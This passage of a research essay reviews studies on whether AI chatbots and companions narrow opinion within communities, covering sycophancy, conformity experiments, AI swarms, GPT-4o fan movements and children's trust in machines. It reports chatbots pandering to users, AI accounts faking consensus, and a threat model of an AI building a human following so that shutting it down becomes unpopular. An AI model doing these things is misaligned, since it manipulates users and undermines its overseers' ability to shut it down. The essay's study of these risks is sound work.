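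This is good evidence that language is narrowing but weaker evidence that opinions are, since two people can write in the same style on opposite sides of a planning dispute. Style could still affect opinions in the long run, because the slanted writing assistants in Jakesch's and Williams-Ceci's experiments changed what people thought as well as what they wrote. But those assistants favoured particular views, which a shared style need not do, and nobody has yet followed a community long enough to see whether its members' views converge as their prose does.

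### The dispute over the Financial Times analysis

On 28 March 2026, the Financial Times published Burn-Murdoch's *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, which seemed to show that chatbots pull everyone towards the same views. It reported that popular chatbots steer people away from extreme positions. Grok steered them towards the centre-right, and GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek towards the centre-left. This held even when the chatbots knew the user's politics. The chatbots also almost never endorsed conspiracy theories, such as a link between vaccines and autism.

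Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) notes that the article drew on the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey, and on the writer Dan Williams's argument that social media took influence away from experts and that language models will return it. *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (Roper, 2026) quotes Williams calling the models "a technocratising force".

Burn-Murdoch's analysis simulated changes of opinion instead of measuring them in real people, according to a critique in the online magazine UnHerd (2026). He had language models play the users and gave half of them opinions based on the survey. These simulated users discussed politics with the chatbots. He then calculated each user's new opinion as a weighted average of their original position (80%) and the chatbot's reply (20%).

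A critic in UnHerd objects that the 20% is arbitrary. Burn-Murdoch justified it with a study in which chatbots were told to persuade people, and ordinary chatbots are not. The critic adds that nobody has shown that a language model playing a person responds to arguments as a person would. Both objections are sound. The critic also accuses Burn-Murdoch of ignoring sycophancy, which is less fair, since he checked what happened when the chatbots knew which side the user was on.

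The weighted average has another problem, which matters more than the exact weight. Simulated users can become more extreme only if the chatbot's reply is more extreme than they are. For a user at 9 on a scale from 0 to 10, a reply at 6 produces a new opinion of 8.4. Even if the chatbot gives in almost completely and replies at 8, the new opinion is 8.8, which counts as a small step towards the centre. Real people can become more extreme after a more moderate reply, because partial agreement from a seemingly neutral source may make them more confident. So the analysis is useful evidence about the positions that chatbots take, but it assumes their effect on people rather than measuring it.

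Another study with simulated users, *AI Pandering* (2026), seems to contradict it. Language models played people with various political outlooks, who hinted at their views without naming them. In conversations about immigration, elections and vaccines, ChatGPT and Grok moved towards the user's starting view 60% to 90% of the time. The chatbots also recommended different news sources to different users and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts. They adapted most to the most extreme users.

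Both findings can be true of the same conversation, because one analysis measured how far the chatbot moved and the other measured where it ended up. A chatbot that starts at 5 and moves to 7 to please a user at 9 has pandered, but its answer is still more moderate than the user's.

More simulations of this kind will not show which effect is stronger, because simulated users have no beliefs to change. They also don't choose which chatbot to use, get annoyed and leave, or discuss the matter at home. The experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann involved real people and found that the chatbot flattered them but still moved their views closer together. This result supports Burn-Murdoch's conclusion better than his own method does, though mainly for decisions that involve little group loyalty.

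### Chatbots that disagree politely

A third possibility is that a chatbot argues against whatever each user believes. Hruschka and Appel (2026), in *Reducing political polarization through conversations with artificial intelligence*, tested this in two experiments with 1,035 American adults. Two versions of the chatbot challenged participants' most polarised views, on subjects such as gun regulation and aid to Ukraine. One argued firmly and directly. The other also made counterarguments, but accepted that other views could be reasonable and asked questions. A third version discussed something unrelated to politics.

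People who heard counterarguments ended up with less extreme views than those who had the non-political conversation, so the distance between positions shrank. The polite version also reduced the other kind of polarisation, dislike of opponents. It made people feel warmer towards those who disagreed with them, readier to admit the limits of their own knowledge, and more willing to talk to opponents again, whether human or AI.

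Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, also found that AI reduced polarisation in two American trials on immigration and the war in Ukraine. The reduction in the first trial was 20 percentage points and lasted a month. The chatbot in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) speaks for the other party in a casual tone, tells stories from everyday life and acknowledges what is reasonable in the user's view before disagreeing.

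It is hard to get people to use a chatbot that disagrees with them when nobody is paying them. Participants in Rathje's experiments avoided the disagreeable chatbot and thought it was biased. Courtesy may partly solve this, since it made people more willing to have another such conversation, but they only reported this in a survey, which is easier than giving up an agreeable companion. If a developer built polite disagreement into a popular chatbot for everyone, it would probably narrow the gap between communities and expose members of like-minded communities to arguments they rarely hear from each other.

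### When the chatbot answers the group

Burn-Murdoch's averaging rule is unproven as a description of people, but it illustrates why the position of the chatbot's reply matters so much. In the two communities that disagree about restricting cars, A's members are at 1, 3, 5 and 7 and B's are at 3, 5, 7 and 9. Suppose everyone has one conversation and moves 20% of the way towards the reply.

| Where the chatbot's reply falls | Variance within each community | Gap between averages |
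|---|---|---|
| No conversation | 5 | 2 |
| Halfway between the user's view and a shared default of 5 | 4.05 | 1.8 |
| One point further out than the user, on the user's side of 5 | 5.73 | 2.1 |
| At the community's supposed view, 2 for A and 8 for B | 3.2 | 2.8 |

In the first kind of conversation, the chatbot flatters people but still pulls them all slightly towards the same view. This probably happens when someone asks an ordinary assistant about a policy or a fact. Models give similar answers, their sycophancy is limited, and real people with opposite leanings have moved closer together after talking to a chatbot.

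Echoing is more likely to outweigh the pull towards the same views when a companion acts as a friend, the user keeps arguing and the question has no settled answer. It also does so when a developer or user has told the chatbot to be especially agreeable. Even then, under the averaging rule, a reply that only moves towards the user's view won't make the user more extreme. For that to happen, the chatbot has to express a more extreme version of the view or supply facts on only one side of it. Such conversations would move neighbours' views further apart unless they already agreed.

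Only the last row matches the worry about uniform opinion within communities, because there the chatbot infers what to say from the user's group and gives everyone in it much the same answer. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) separates this from ordinary sycophancy, in which the user states an opinion and the model goes along with it. Here the model has only a label, such as the user's party, and has to infer what someone with that label would think. This is worse for dissenters. In studies that Sourati and colleagues review, a model told to speak for a group often captures only the group's average view, and sometimes an outsider's stereotype of it. A Baptist who supports abortion rights would then get the answer meant for a typical Baptist.

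The effect exists, but it was small in the models tested so far. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) compares two small models' answers to Democrats and Republicans. After training on political feedback, Mistral-7B gave different answers on 19% to 24% of questions, but its political direction shifted only slightly. Qwen2.5-1.5B changed 3% to 4% of its answers, and its political direction barely shifted. Larger commercial models could respond more strongly or more weakly.

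A companion may also become less likely to give a user his group's usual views the longer they talk. If a new companion's only information about a man is that he goes to a certain church, it has to infer his views from that. After a year of conversation it has a record of what he has said himself, including his doubts, and needs to infer less. If it still tailors its answers to please him, it will echo him rather than his congregation. This has not been tested, but it suggests that storing what a user has said and storing which group he belongs to could have opposite effects on a community.

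The same study describes a second way communities could become uniform, even if the chatbot knows nothing about its user. If different political groups use different models, and developers train each model on its own users' feedback, the models' answers may diverge. A dissenter would then get the majority's answer, because the majority's feedback had shaped the model. Languages may already divide chatbot users to some extent, since *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* cites research in which older GPT models gave significantly different answers about abortion depending on whether the question was in Polish or Swedish. In communities that share a language, this would happen only if members stayed with their own chatbot and the developer kept training it on what they like. At present, most people use a few general assistants whose developers collect feedback from all sides.

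## Can a machine exert peer pressure?

Peer pressure is a group's influence on a member who would otherwise disagree with it. The argument that AI companions could make communities uniform assumes that people the companions don't persuade will conform because of peer pressure. Neighbours can exert that pressure without AI. It is less clear whether a chatbot can add to it, or perhaps relieve it.

### What Asch found

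In 1951 the psychologist Solomon Asch put college students into groups and asked everyone to say aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The answer was obvious, but all except one person in each group were working for Asch, and in 12 of the 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer before the real participant's turn came. A quarter of the students never gave in. Overall, students went along with the group in 32% of those rounds according to *Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer, Read and colleagues, 2018), and in 37% according to other accounts.

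*LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) notes that conformity fell from about 32% to about 5.5% when just one other person gave the right answer. It also fell steeply when the other dissenter gave a wrong answer that differed from the majority's, so breaking the unanimity was enough even if nobody agreed with the student. Increasing the majority beyond about four people made little difference.

In 1955 the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished two reasons for going along with a group. Informational conformity means adopting a group's view because its agreement looks like evidence. A woman new to a village who hears from everyone that the river path floods in March has good reason to believe it. Normative conformity means going along with a group to be accepted or to avoid disapproval, whether or not one shares its view. An atheist who bows his head while his in-laws say grace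 is conforming in this way.

Psychologists usually treat Asch's result as normative, because the students could see the right answer for themselves. This fits with the finding that participants who wrote their answers privately tended to resist the group. Haun and Tomasello (2011) found a similar pattern in preschool children, who conformed to their peers more in public than in private.

A community can therefore sound more uniform than it is. In the example about restricting cars, the private answers of community A's members are 1, 3, 5 and 7, which gives a variance of 5. If the member who privately answers 7 says 3 whenever the neighbours are listening, the variance of the spoken answers is only 2. An anonymous survey would still show the disagreement, but a child growing up there would hear less of it.

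The group also has to matter to the person. *LLMs Trust Their Own* describes a 1990 version of the experiment in which public conformity was 58% when the majority belonged to the participant's own group and 8% when it didn't. Vollmer and colleagues cite a review of 133 replications, which found that conformity has declined since the 1950s and is higher in collectivist societies.

A companion could affect peer pressure in three ways. It could act as another member of the majority, tell its user what the majority thinks, or side with a user who disagrees with everyone else.

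### Joining the majority

Vollmer and colleagues replaced Asch's helpers with three small humanoid robots called Snap, Crackle and Pop. Of 60 adults, a third judged the lines alone, a third after hearing three people who gave wrong answers, and a third after hearing the robots. The people led adults to make mistakes, but the robots had no detectable effect. The team then tested 43 children aged 7 to 9, about half of them alone and half with the robots. When the robots were wrong, the children with them made more mistakes than those who answered alone, and 74% of those mistakes matched the robots' answer. The children did no worse when the robots were right, so the robots weren't simply distracting them.

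This suggests that machines may be able to put pressure on children that adults can resist. But no children in the study answered alongside other children, so it can't show how robots compare with classmates. The children may also have been deferring to the adult who brought the robots to their school. And giving a wrong answer about a line is very different from changing one's religion. Even the adult result is uncertain, since *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) cites one earlier experiment in which people ignored a group of robots and another, with a different set-up, in which people followed the group.

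The robots only announced their answers, whereas a chatbot can explain itself. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, gave 165 people moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. Some participants joined a video call with six actors who all gave answers that most people reject. Others heard the same answers from a robotic voice they believed was an AI. The voice influenced people about as much as the actors did if it gave a sentence or two of reasoning, but less if it gave only an answer. The exact sizes of these effects are doubtful, because the paper measures distance from the control group's answers but counts a smaller distance as more conformity. In any case, a single voice that influences people by giving reasons is closer to persuasion than to peer pressure.

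Song, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, came closer to testing a crowd by having 94 people discuss two social issues with one, three or five chatbots that all held the same opinion. The arguments were the same however many chatbots delivered them, so any difference had to come from the number of chatbots. When the chatbots disagreed with a participant, a single one moved opinions slightly away from its view on average, by 0.16 points, while three moved them 0.51 points towards theirs. With five, the shift was no longer reliably larger than with one, perhaps because some people resented the pressure and resisted it.

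Of people who talked to one chatbot, 3% said they felt pressure to agree, compared with 12% for three chatbots and 20% for five. One participant, on learning that the other three "all agree", briefly felt "like an outsider". But people didn't think an opinion was better supported because more chatbots held it. Song and colleagues suggest that people see several chatbots as one system repeating itself. On this evidence the influence was normative, meaning that it came from a wish to fit in. This is odd, because these chatbots couldn't include people in a social group or exclude them from one.

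*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) also reports signs of informational conformity. Participants predicted facts about strangers, such as whether a defendant would reoffend, and could change their answers after seeing advice from a panel of AIs. On the reoffending question, people whose first answer differed from the majority's switched 67% of the time when all five advisers agreed, 38% when one dissented and 21% when two did. Disagreement among the advisers may not explain the whole drop, because the researchers didn't assign it at random and the advisers probably agreed more often on easier cases. Giving the advisers human faces and names made no difference on average.

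The two studies probably found different results because their questions differed. Several AIs that agree on a checkable fact can seem like experts, but on a matter of opinion they seem more like a clique. The worry about communities mostly concerns opinions, so pressure from several chatbots might change what people say more than what they believe. However, Song's participants did report some change in their views.

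Most real groups would contain both people and AI. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), mixed groups described an abstract shape over 40 rounds. In each round, participants worked in random pairs and saw their partner's description afterwards.

| Share of AI in the group | How alike the final descriptions were, compared with all-human groups |
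|---|---|
| One in eight | 8% more alike |
| One in three | 23% less alike |
| Half | 14.5% less alike |
| Three in four | About 4% more alike |

A few AI agents helped people agree, a moderate number hindered agreement, and a large number restored it, but on different words. Groups led by people settled on words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while groups with a large majority of AI agents settled on "triangle" and "asymmetrical". The agents sounded alike from the start and changed less than people did. When the researchers told the agents to adopt more of their partners' wording, the agents had less influence on the content, which suggests that a sycophantic AI would be poor at leading opinion.

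People rarely have strong feelings about abstract shapes, so they might resist pressure for longer on a subject like abortion. The experiment also gives some reason to doubt that AI companions would push people towards their own community's opinion, since agents that run on similar models would pull every town towards the same default.

### Majorities that don't exist

Online, a majority can consist entirely of software. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that one operator could run thousands of AI accounts that remember past conversations, vary their style and spend months inside a community. The article, published in *Science* in January 2026, calls the result "synthetic consensus" (quoted in UBC's *AI swarms could hijack democracy*, 2026). Such accounts could make one view look popular everywhere. They could also give each community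 its own false majority and keep communities apart, which is much closer to the worry about uniform opinion within communities.

Most of this is a forecast. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, and that 1% of users saw 70% of its posts. They think AI will remove the limits of cost and speed that held back human operators. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* describes a real case, in which University of Zurich researchers secretly posted 1,783 AI-written comments on a forum where people invite others to change their minds. But they were testing whether AI comments could persuade people, not whether a fake majority could.

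An AI account can also affect a community by changing whom people listen to. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), 70.2% of people who could follow a bot did so at least once, and participants tended to follow humans whose views were close to the bot's. About half of those exposed to the bot reported having interacted with one, but it still influenced the group. The bot was accurate, and people's beliefs became more accurate too. A bot that promoted a fixed set of opinions could sort people in the same way, making their new circles more uniform even if it changed nobody's mind.

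### Reporting what others think

A companion can exert peer pressure without seeming like a peer, by telling its user what the user's real peers think. Suppose a girl asks whether it would be strange to skip church camp, and her companion replies that most girls in her youth group are going. The pressure then comes from the youth group, so being as indifferent to machines as adults were to Vollmer's robots would give her little protection. Song and colleagues similarly distinguish norms that computers pass on, for example by reporting how many people recycle, from norms that chatbots create by agreeing with each other.

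Nobody seems to have tested whether AI companions can exert peer pressure by telling users what their peers think. The closest evidence comes from a slanted AI assistant. Its effect on users' beliefs about what scientists think of social media lasted longer than its effect on their own opinions. This finding may not apply to classmates, because users can check a claim about classmates by asking them.

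The companion might also be guessing from a stereotype of the girl's church, and repeating the guess to every girl in the group could make it come true. If half the youth group privately dreads camp and nobody admits it, however, a companion that accurately reported this would relieve the pressure on all of them. But it would have to pass on what they had told it in confidence, and most people would object to that.

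### Taking the dissenter's side

Asch's results suggest that a companion could do more to weaken a majority than to strengthen it. Adding one more person to a majority of four or more had little effect on conformity, but giving the subject a single ally cut it by more than four-fifths. If a companion worked as an ally in the same way, a chatbot that backed lone dissenters could make the opinions voiced in a community much more varied, and the person at 7 in the car example might stop saying 3.

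Sycophancy causes trouble elsewhere, but it might help here, because it would lead a chatbot to agree with the only atheist in a religious village. The chatbot would agree with the believers too, but the atheist would gain the most because nobody else nearby shares that view.

In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested AI support for dissenters in 24 groups of four. Each group had three members in senior roles and one in a junior role who held the minority view. In one version, an AI joined the discussion every eight turns and challenged the majority, usually with a question. This made the atmosphere more flexible and participants more satisfied.

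In the other version, the junior could also send the AI a private message, which the AI reworded and posted as its own view. *Amplifying Minority Voices* (2025) had proposed this as a way to spare dissenters a direct confrontation. Juniors took part more, but they felt less safe and less satisfied. They may have disliked watching the group dismiss their opinions as a machine's. Dissenters seem to have been better off with an AI that raised its own objections than with one that spoke for them.

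An AI companion would probably help less than Asch's 5.5% suggests, mainly because that figure comes from a question with a right answer. *Conformity in Large Language Models* (2024) cites a 1969 study by Allen and Levine, which found that another dissenter reduces conformity on factual questions but has less effect on matters of opinion. Asch's ally also spoke up in front of the whole group. A companion on a phone might reassure a teenager the night before a difficult conversation, but the rest of the family never hears it disagree with them. An experiment could test fairly cheaply whether such private support is enough.

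The companion may also give in to peer pressure. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that language models tend to adopt an answer when told that others agree on it, and that the effect grows until the reported group reaches about five. If a user writes that everyone at church is sure of something, the companion may side with the church. In a long conversation, it is more likely to side with the user, because only the user is there to push back.

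This assumes the companion is free to agree with its user. A general assistant mostly is, so it may well help dissenters. But an app whose operator has told it to defend a community's doctrine would give a doubter the same answers as the neighbours do, and the doubter would lose a possible source of support.

### Groups that formed around a chatbot

In 2025, people who had apparently never met began posting similar messages about spirals, recursion and AI that had "awakened". The fullest description is in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025), for which Lopez read through hundreds of Reddit accounts, perhaps thousands. Lopez found almost no such cases before January 2025 and a sudden rise at the start of April, mostly among people using GPT-4o in ChatGPT. Typically, a user reported that a personality had emerged in the chatbot and then posted its manifestos online. Many users also started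 forums or shared "seeds", prompts meant to produce a similar personality in somebody else's chatbot.

The rise came just after an update to GPT-4o in late March, which suggests that the AI was an important source of these ideas. It makes sense that people talking to the same model would come away with the same symbols. But people did much of the spreading. In the few full conversations that Lopez found, the user had often started with a seed from somewhere else. When Lopez tried some seeds on a newer model, about half worked. Users copied messages between chatbots, and they often set up their own forums after moderators elsewhere removed their posts. Those who believed the chatbot was conscious also had a motive to spread the ideas, since they may have thought they were helping it.

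It is doubtful how much these people agreed. Lopez couldn't tell whether they shared an ideology or only a set of themes, and some chatbots rejected the spiral ideas when their users did, so they seem to have been repeating their users' views. The users were also unusual to begin with. Lopez thought the strongest predictors of involvement were heavy use of cannabis or psychedelics, mental illness or neurodivergence, and an interest in mysticism. Because Lopez searched for accounts that fitted the pattern, the collection was bound to look more uniform than the users as a whole.

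The campaign to keep GPT-4o was closer to an ordinary consumer protest. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT in August 2025, restored it after users objected, and retired it in February 2026. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 posts with the campaign's hashtag and found that users made the same demand for many different reasons. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) found that about 27% of a sample of 1,482 posts expressed attachment to the model as a companion or something similar. Other users complained that they had built their work around it, or argued that customers should be able to choose.

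*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to users' emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. That may be true of the attached users, even if the model never argued for anything. But the company prompted the campaign to keep GPT-4o by withdrawing the model from everyone at once, and people organised the campaign on X. The posts also can't show how far GPT-4o's users agreed with each other, because those who were happy to see it go had no reason to use the campaign's hashtag.

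*The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model* imagines a future AI that deliberately builds a human following so that shutting it down becomes unpopular. Its author is very uncertain about the scenario, which requires an AI that can plan over long periods and influence people at scale but can't yet safely seize power directly. Even in this scenario, followers don't end up thinking alike. Some are true believers and others are opportunists, and the AI tailors its message to each group.

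The spiral forums and the GPT-4o campaign both brought together scattered individuals rather than converting an existing town or congregation. A spiral forum member may still live with a family that finds the forum's ideas baffling, in which case the chatbot has added a disagreement within the family.

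## Do children take on opinions from the voices that teach them to speak?

The people in the spiral forums had families, habits and opinions long before they used a chatbot. A two-year-old has hardly any opinions to overturn, so small children look like the easiest people for a companion to influence. Vosloo and Aptel (2025), in *Beyond algorithms*, an article for UNICEF's research office, warn that persuasive chatbots could shape children's "beliefs, behaviors, and even sense of identity". They think biases in the AI could cause this even if nobody intends it.

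An AI companion could make a community's children think alike only if they learned much of their language from it, absorbed views about people and society along with the words, believed it when humans contradicted it, and still held those views as adults.

### Can a machine teach a child to talk?

Young babies can hear differences between the sounds of every language, but between 6 and 12 months they get much worse at hearing differences that their own language doesn't use. *Foreign-language experience in infancy* (Kuhl, Tsao and Liu, 2003) tested whether a little Mandarin at nine months could prevent this decline in American infants from English-speaking homes. Over four weeks, one group had 12 sessions of 25 minutes in which Mandarin speakers read to them, played with toys and called them by name. A control group had the same sessions in English.

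The researchers then played a Mandarin consonant repeatedly before changing to a similar one. English has neither sound. Infants who turned their heads at the change saw a moving toy as a reward. The Mandarin group scored 65.7% and the control group 56.7%, where guessing would give 50%. After five hours of Mandarin, the American infants did as well as infants in Taiwan who had heard it all their lives, although only ten infants in the Mandarin group finished the study.

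In a second experiment, other infants watched or only heard DVD recordings of the same speakers with the same books and toys. They learned nothing measurable, even though the recordings contained more speech than the live sessions, about 50,000 syllables compared with 33,000. The infants paid less attention to the recordings, so boredom may be part of the reason. But those who could see the speaker paid more attention than those who only heard the sound, and they learned no more. Kuhl and colleagues suggest that infants need social cues, such as an adult glancing at a toy while naming it.

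Later research on video calls is more relevant to companions than research on DVDs, because a companion can respond to the child. *Young Children Learning from Touch Screens* describes an experiment that taught toddlers invented verbs such as "meeping", which meant turning a toy in a certain way. Some toddlers learned from a person in the room, some over a video call, and some from a recording of a call with another child. Toddlers learned the verbs about as well over the video call as in person, but didn't learn them from the recording.

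Troseth, Strouse and colleagues (2018) got a less encouraging result with a harder task in *Let's Chat*. A woman looked into a bucket and said she could see a "modi", and 176 toddlers aged about 2 or 2½ had to work out which of two objects she meant. Toddlers of both ages learned the word when she was in the room and responding to them. Neither age group learned it from a screen, even when she used the child's name and waited for their attention. The older toddlers also learned it from a woman in the room who ignored their reactions, so her presence seems to have mattered more than her responsiveness.

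In an earlier experiment that Troseth and colleagues describe, two-year-olds did follow instructions from a woman on a screen after she had spent five minutes chatting and playing games with them. The toddlers in the "modi" experiment had no such introduction, and most had never seen a video call. Children may need to get to know a partner on a screen before they learn from it, and daily conversations with an AI companion would give them plenty of time to do that.

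Company also helps infants learn the sounds of a language. In another study by Kuhl, infants who watched language videos with another baby showed more mature brain responses to the new sounds than infants who watched alone, according to UConn Today's *Infants Are More Likely to Learn When With a Peer* (2018).

In all these experiments, the voice belonged to a human. There is less research on talking machines, and most of it involves children who can already speak. Two-year-olds will keep a conversation going with a toy robot if its replies stay on the subject, according to *Social robots in research on social and cognitive development*. In *Chatbot dialogic reading boosts comprehension for Chinese kindergarteners with higher language skills*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues had 148 children from poorer families in Beijing, mostly aged 5 or 6, read stories with a chatbot or a human. The chatbot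 helped children learn words and understand the stories about as well as the human did. In *Parent led vs AI guided dialogic reading*, a study of 67 children aged 5 to 8, those who read with an AI understood the story better than those who read with a parent, and learned about as many words. The children who read with a parent showed more emotion and talked more about the story.

So a child of about five can learn words from a machine, but this doesn't show that a machine could teach a baby a first language. The toys now on sale would probably be poor at it. *Toys that listen, talk, and play* (2026) notes that they run on language models similar to those in adult chatbots, whereas older talking dolls such as Hello Barbie could hold only limited conversations. The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* describes a study in which researchers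 filmed 14 young children with one of these toys, Curio's Gabbo. The toy sometimes ignored interruptions and mistook parents' voices for the child's. When a three-year-old said "I'm sad", it misheard, said it was a happy little bot and asked what to talk about next. When another three-year-old offered it an imaginary present, the toy said it couldn't open the present and changed the subject.

Better speech recognition will fix some of this, but for now these machines are worst at recognizing the speech of the youngest children, who are also the most impressionable.

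### Chatbot words in human mouths

Adults already pick up words from chatbots. In *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT edit human-written texts to identify the words it uses more than people do. "Delve" was at or near the top of the list. They then searched for these words in 824,634 podcast episodes, after screening out scripted ones, because a host who reads out a chatbot's text hasn't adopted its vocabulary.

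The team estimated how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT by combining the frequencies of other words that had followed the same trend before its release. In science and technology podcasts, use of "delve" rose to 44% above that estimate 13 to 18 months after the release. The rise was about 31% in business podcasts, and sports podcasts showed none. Of the 36 words most typical of ChatGPT, 28 became more common, though the increase was clear for only 13.

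A further experiment suggests how this happens. Its 496 participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that always used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, they described new pictures aloud, using the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 had noticed anything about the chatbot's choice of words.

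If adults absorb a machine's words in minutes without noticing, small children probably do too. But sharing a chatbot's words or writing style is very different from sharing its opinions. Someone can say "mug" instead of "cup" without changing their mind about anything. The shift in vocabulary also followed the model rather than the community. ChatGPT tended to use the same words with everyone, so if opinions also spread with those words, views would become more alike everywhere, not just within each community.

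Use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024 and then fell below the estimate, by 15% in science and technology podcasts and by 35% in a sample of podcasts of all kinds. OpenAI's later models used the word less, but Yakura and colleagues think that speakers also dropped it once it became known as a sign of AI writing. People care what their words suggest about them, so a community that disliked chatbots might well resist their vocabulary. Other words, such as "boast" and "meticulous", attracted less attention and stayed in use.

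Some words imply an opinion. A child who only ever hears of "illegal aliens" learns something different from a child who hears of "undocumented migrants", even before either knows what a border is. Researchers could repeat the picture game with pairs of terms like these and then ask people about immigration policy. If people's word choices changed but their answers didn't, that would be strong evidence against the idea that people pick up opinions along with language.

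### What a sentence can teach about a group

Grammar may matter as well as vocabulary. In 2012 the psychologists Marjorie Rhodes, Sarah-Jane Leslie and Christina Tworek created a picture book about an invented kind of people called Zarpies. The Zarpies varied in sex, age and race, so their looks didn't set them apart. Some four-year-olds heard general statements, such as "Zarpies are scared of ladybugs". Others heard about one individual at a time, as in "This Zarpie is scared of ladybugs".

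Children who heard the general statements were more likely to treat Zarpies as a natural kind, like tigers. They tended to expect a baby born to Zarpies to grow up with Zarpie traits even if other people raised it. Adults responded similarly. The researchers also led some parents to believe that Zarpies were a distinct kind of people, and those parents made general statements about Zarpies more often when talking to their children. A belief about a group can therefore pass from parent to child without the parent stating it.

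An AI companion could pass on an opinion through its phrasing. Suppose a toy tends to say "boys like trucks" where a careful parent would say "your brother likes trucks". Every child in the nursery who owns the toy would hear the same generalization about boys, and their parents probably wouldn't think to complain.

Noyes and Keil (2020), in *There is no privileged link between kinds and essences early in development*, found that children are flexible in how they explain a group's traits. They told 240 American children aged 4 to 9 about an invented group. General statements about the group always convinced the children that its traits were no accident, but the 4- and 5-year-olds attributed the traits to upbringing. Older children attributed biological traits to the group's nature and cultural traits to upbringing.

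This may not make much difference to the worry about communities. A boy who thinks people across the river are liars because their parents taught them to lie still thinks they are liars. A more serious limitation is that the children had no other source of information about the invented groups. Outside the study, children meet people from across the river or have an uncle who married one of them.

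### The accent of a friend

Children also pay attention to how a speaker sounds. *Infants' Selectively Pay Attention to the Information They Receive* recounts how the psychologist Katherine Kinzler and colleagues showed that six-month-olds prefer to look at someone who has spoken their language in a native accent rather than a foreign one. *The Relative Importance of Language in Guiding Social Preferences Through Development* reports that seven-month-olds prefer a tune introduced by a native speaker.

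In a 2009 study, Kinzler's team asked white American five-year-olds to choose friends from photographs. When the children in the photographs were silent, the five-year-olds chose others of their own race. When they could also hear voices, they preferred a Black child with a native accent to a white child with a foreign one. Growing up with two languages doesn't seem to remove the preference, judging by *Bilingual and monolingual children prefer native-accented speakers*. Kinzler, Corriveau and Harris also found in 2011 that preschool children were more willing to learn a new object's purpose from someone with a native accent, even when that person had spoken only nonsense before.

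Children would presumably trust a companion somewhat more if it had the local accent. The effect is harder to predict if every companion in a Glasgow suburb spoke like a Californian. Children might treat the toy as an outsider, or they might grow up trusting Californians more than they otherwise would. These experiments concern whom children like and learn from, and a child can like a speaker without adopting the speaker's views on immigration.

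Accents also give us reason to doubt that the first voice children learn from has a permanent hold on them. In *The Nurture Assumption* (1998), the psychologist Judith Rich Harris pointed out that the children of immigrants usually end up with their playmates' accent rather than their parents'. If parents can't pass on even their accent when their children's playmates speak differently, it isn't obvious that a toy could pass on a world view.

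### Whom do children believe?

Psychologists use the term selective trust for the way children choose between sources. Before the age of five, children favour familiar people over knowledgeable strangers, according to *Body Knowledge and Emotion Recognition in Preschool Children*. They might also favour a toy they have had since birth. But young children also notice mistakes, and even three-year-olds would rather learn from an accurate robot than an inaccurate one.

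In *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants*, Haber, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 310 American children aged 4 to 6 whom they would consult about science questions, such as how fish breathe underwater. The children chose between a voice assistant they knew, such as Alexa or Siri, and either "a child like you" or a teacher at their school. An experimenter then read out an answer from each. One answer was a real explanation and the other was circular, for example that fish breathe under the water and don't live on land.

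Most children preferred to ask the assistant, and most preferred its answers, whether the alternative was a child or a teacher. They usually rated the assistant as good at explaining even when its answers were circular, but only about half gave the teacher that rating when hers were. Haber and colleagues suggest that children judge machines less critically than they judge people. Their results partly qualify this, because when the alternative was a teacher, children sided with the assistant more often if it had given the real explanation.

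The comparison also favoured the assistant, because the children knew the product well, while the other child and the teacher were strangers shown in photographs. A test against the child's own teacher or mother could easily come out differently.

It isn't clear how trust changes with age. Six-year-olds in this study leaned more towards the teacher than four-year-olds did, perhaps because they had started school and knew what teachers do. Yet in other research that Haber and colleagues cite, 7- and 8-year-olds were more likely than 4- and 5-year-olds to take factual questions to a voice assistant instead of a person. Older children may be better at choosing a source that suits the question.

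Children use voice assistants mostly for facts and seldom for personal or social matters, so they do seem to separate the two kinds of question. This is mildly reassuring, since the worry is mainly about opinions. But small children don't always know which questions are matters of opinion. A five-year-old who asks Alexa who made the world may think this is the same sort of question as why it rains.

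Voice assistants are also a poor stand-in for AI companions, because their makers designed them to be useful rather than loved. Even so, 65% of the 6- to 10-year-olds in a 2021 study thought a voice assistant could be a friend, 46% that it could think and 41% that they could trust it with a secret, according to *Risks and Consequences of Children's Use of Social AI* by Radesky, Bragg and Hiniker. Those children had never used a modern chatbot. Radesky and colleagues argue that children are more likely to follow a machine's advice when they have become attached to it, and report that even middle-school pupils may think ChatGPT is always right.

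Children do trust machines, at least on matters of fact, and they sometimes go along with robots that are plainly wrong about the length of a line. But nobody in these studies tried to change a child's mind about something the family cared about.

### How much do parents pass on?

Nearly everyone learned to speak from people who also hoped to pass on a religion, political views or at least firm views about manners. We can't tell from this how much teaching a child to speak shapes the child's later opinions, but we can see how much the people closest to the child shape them.

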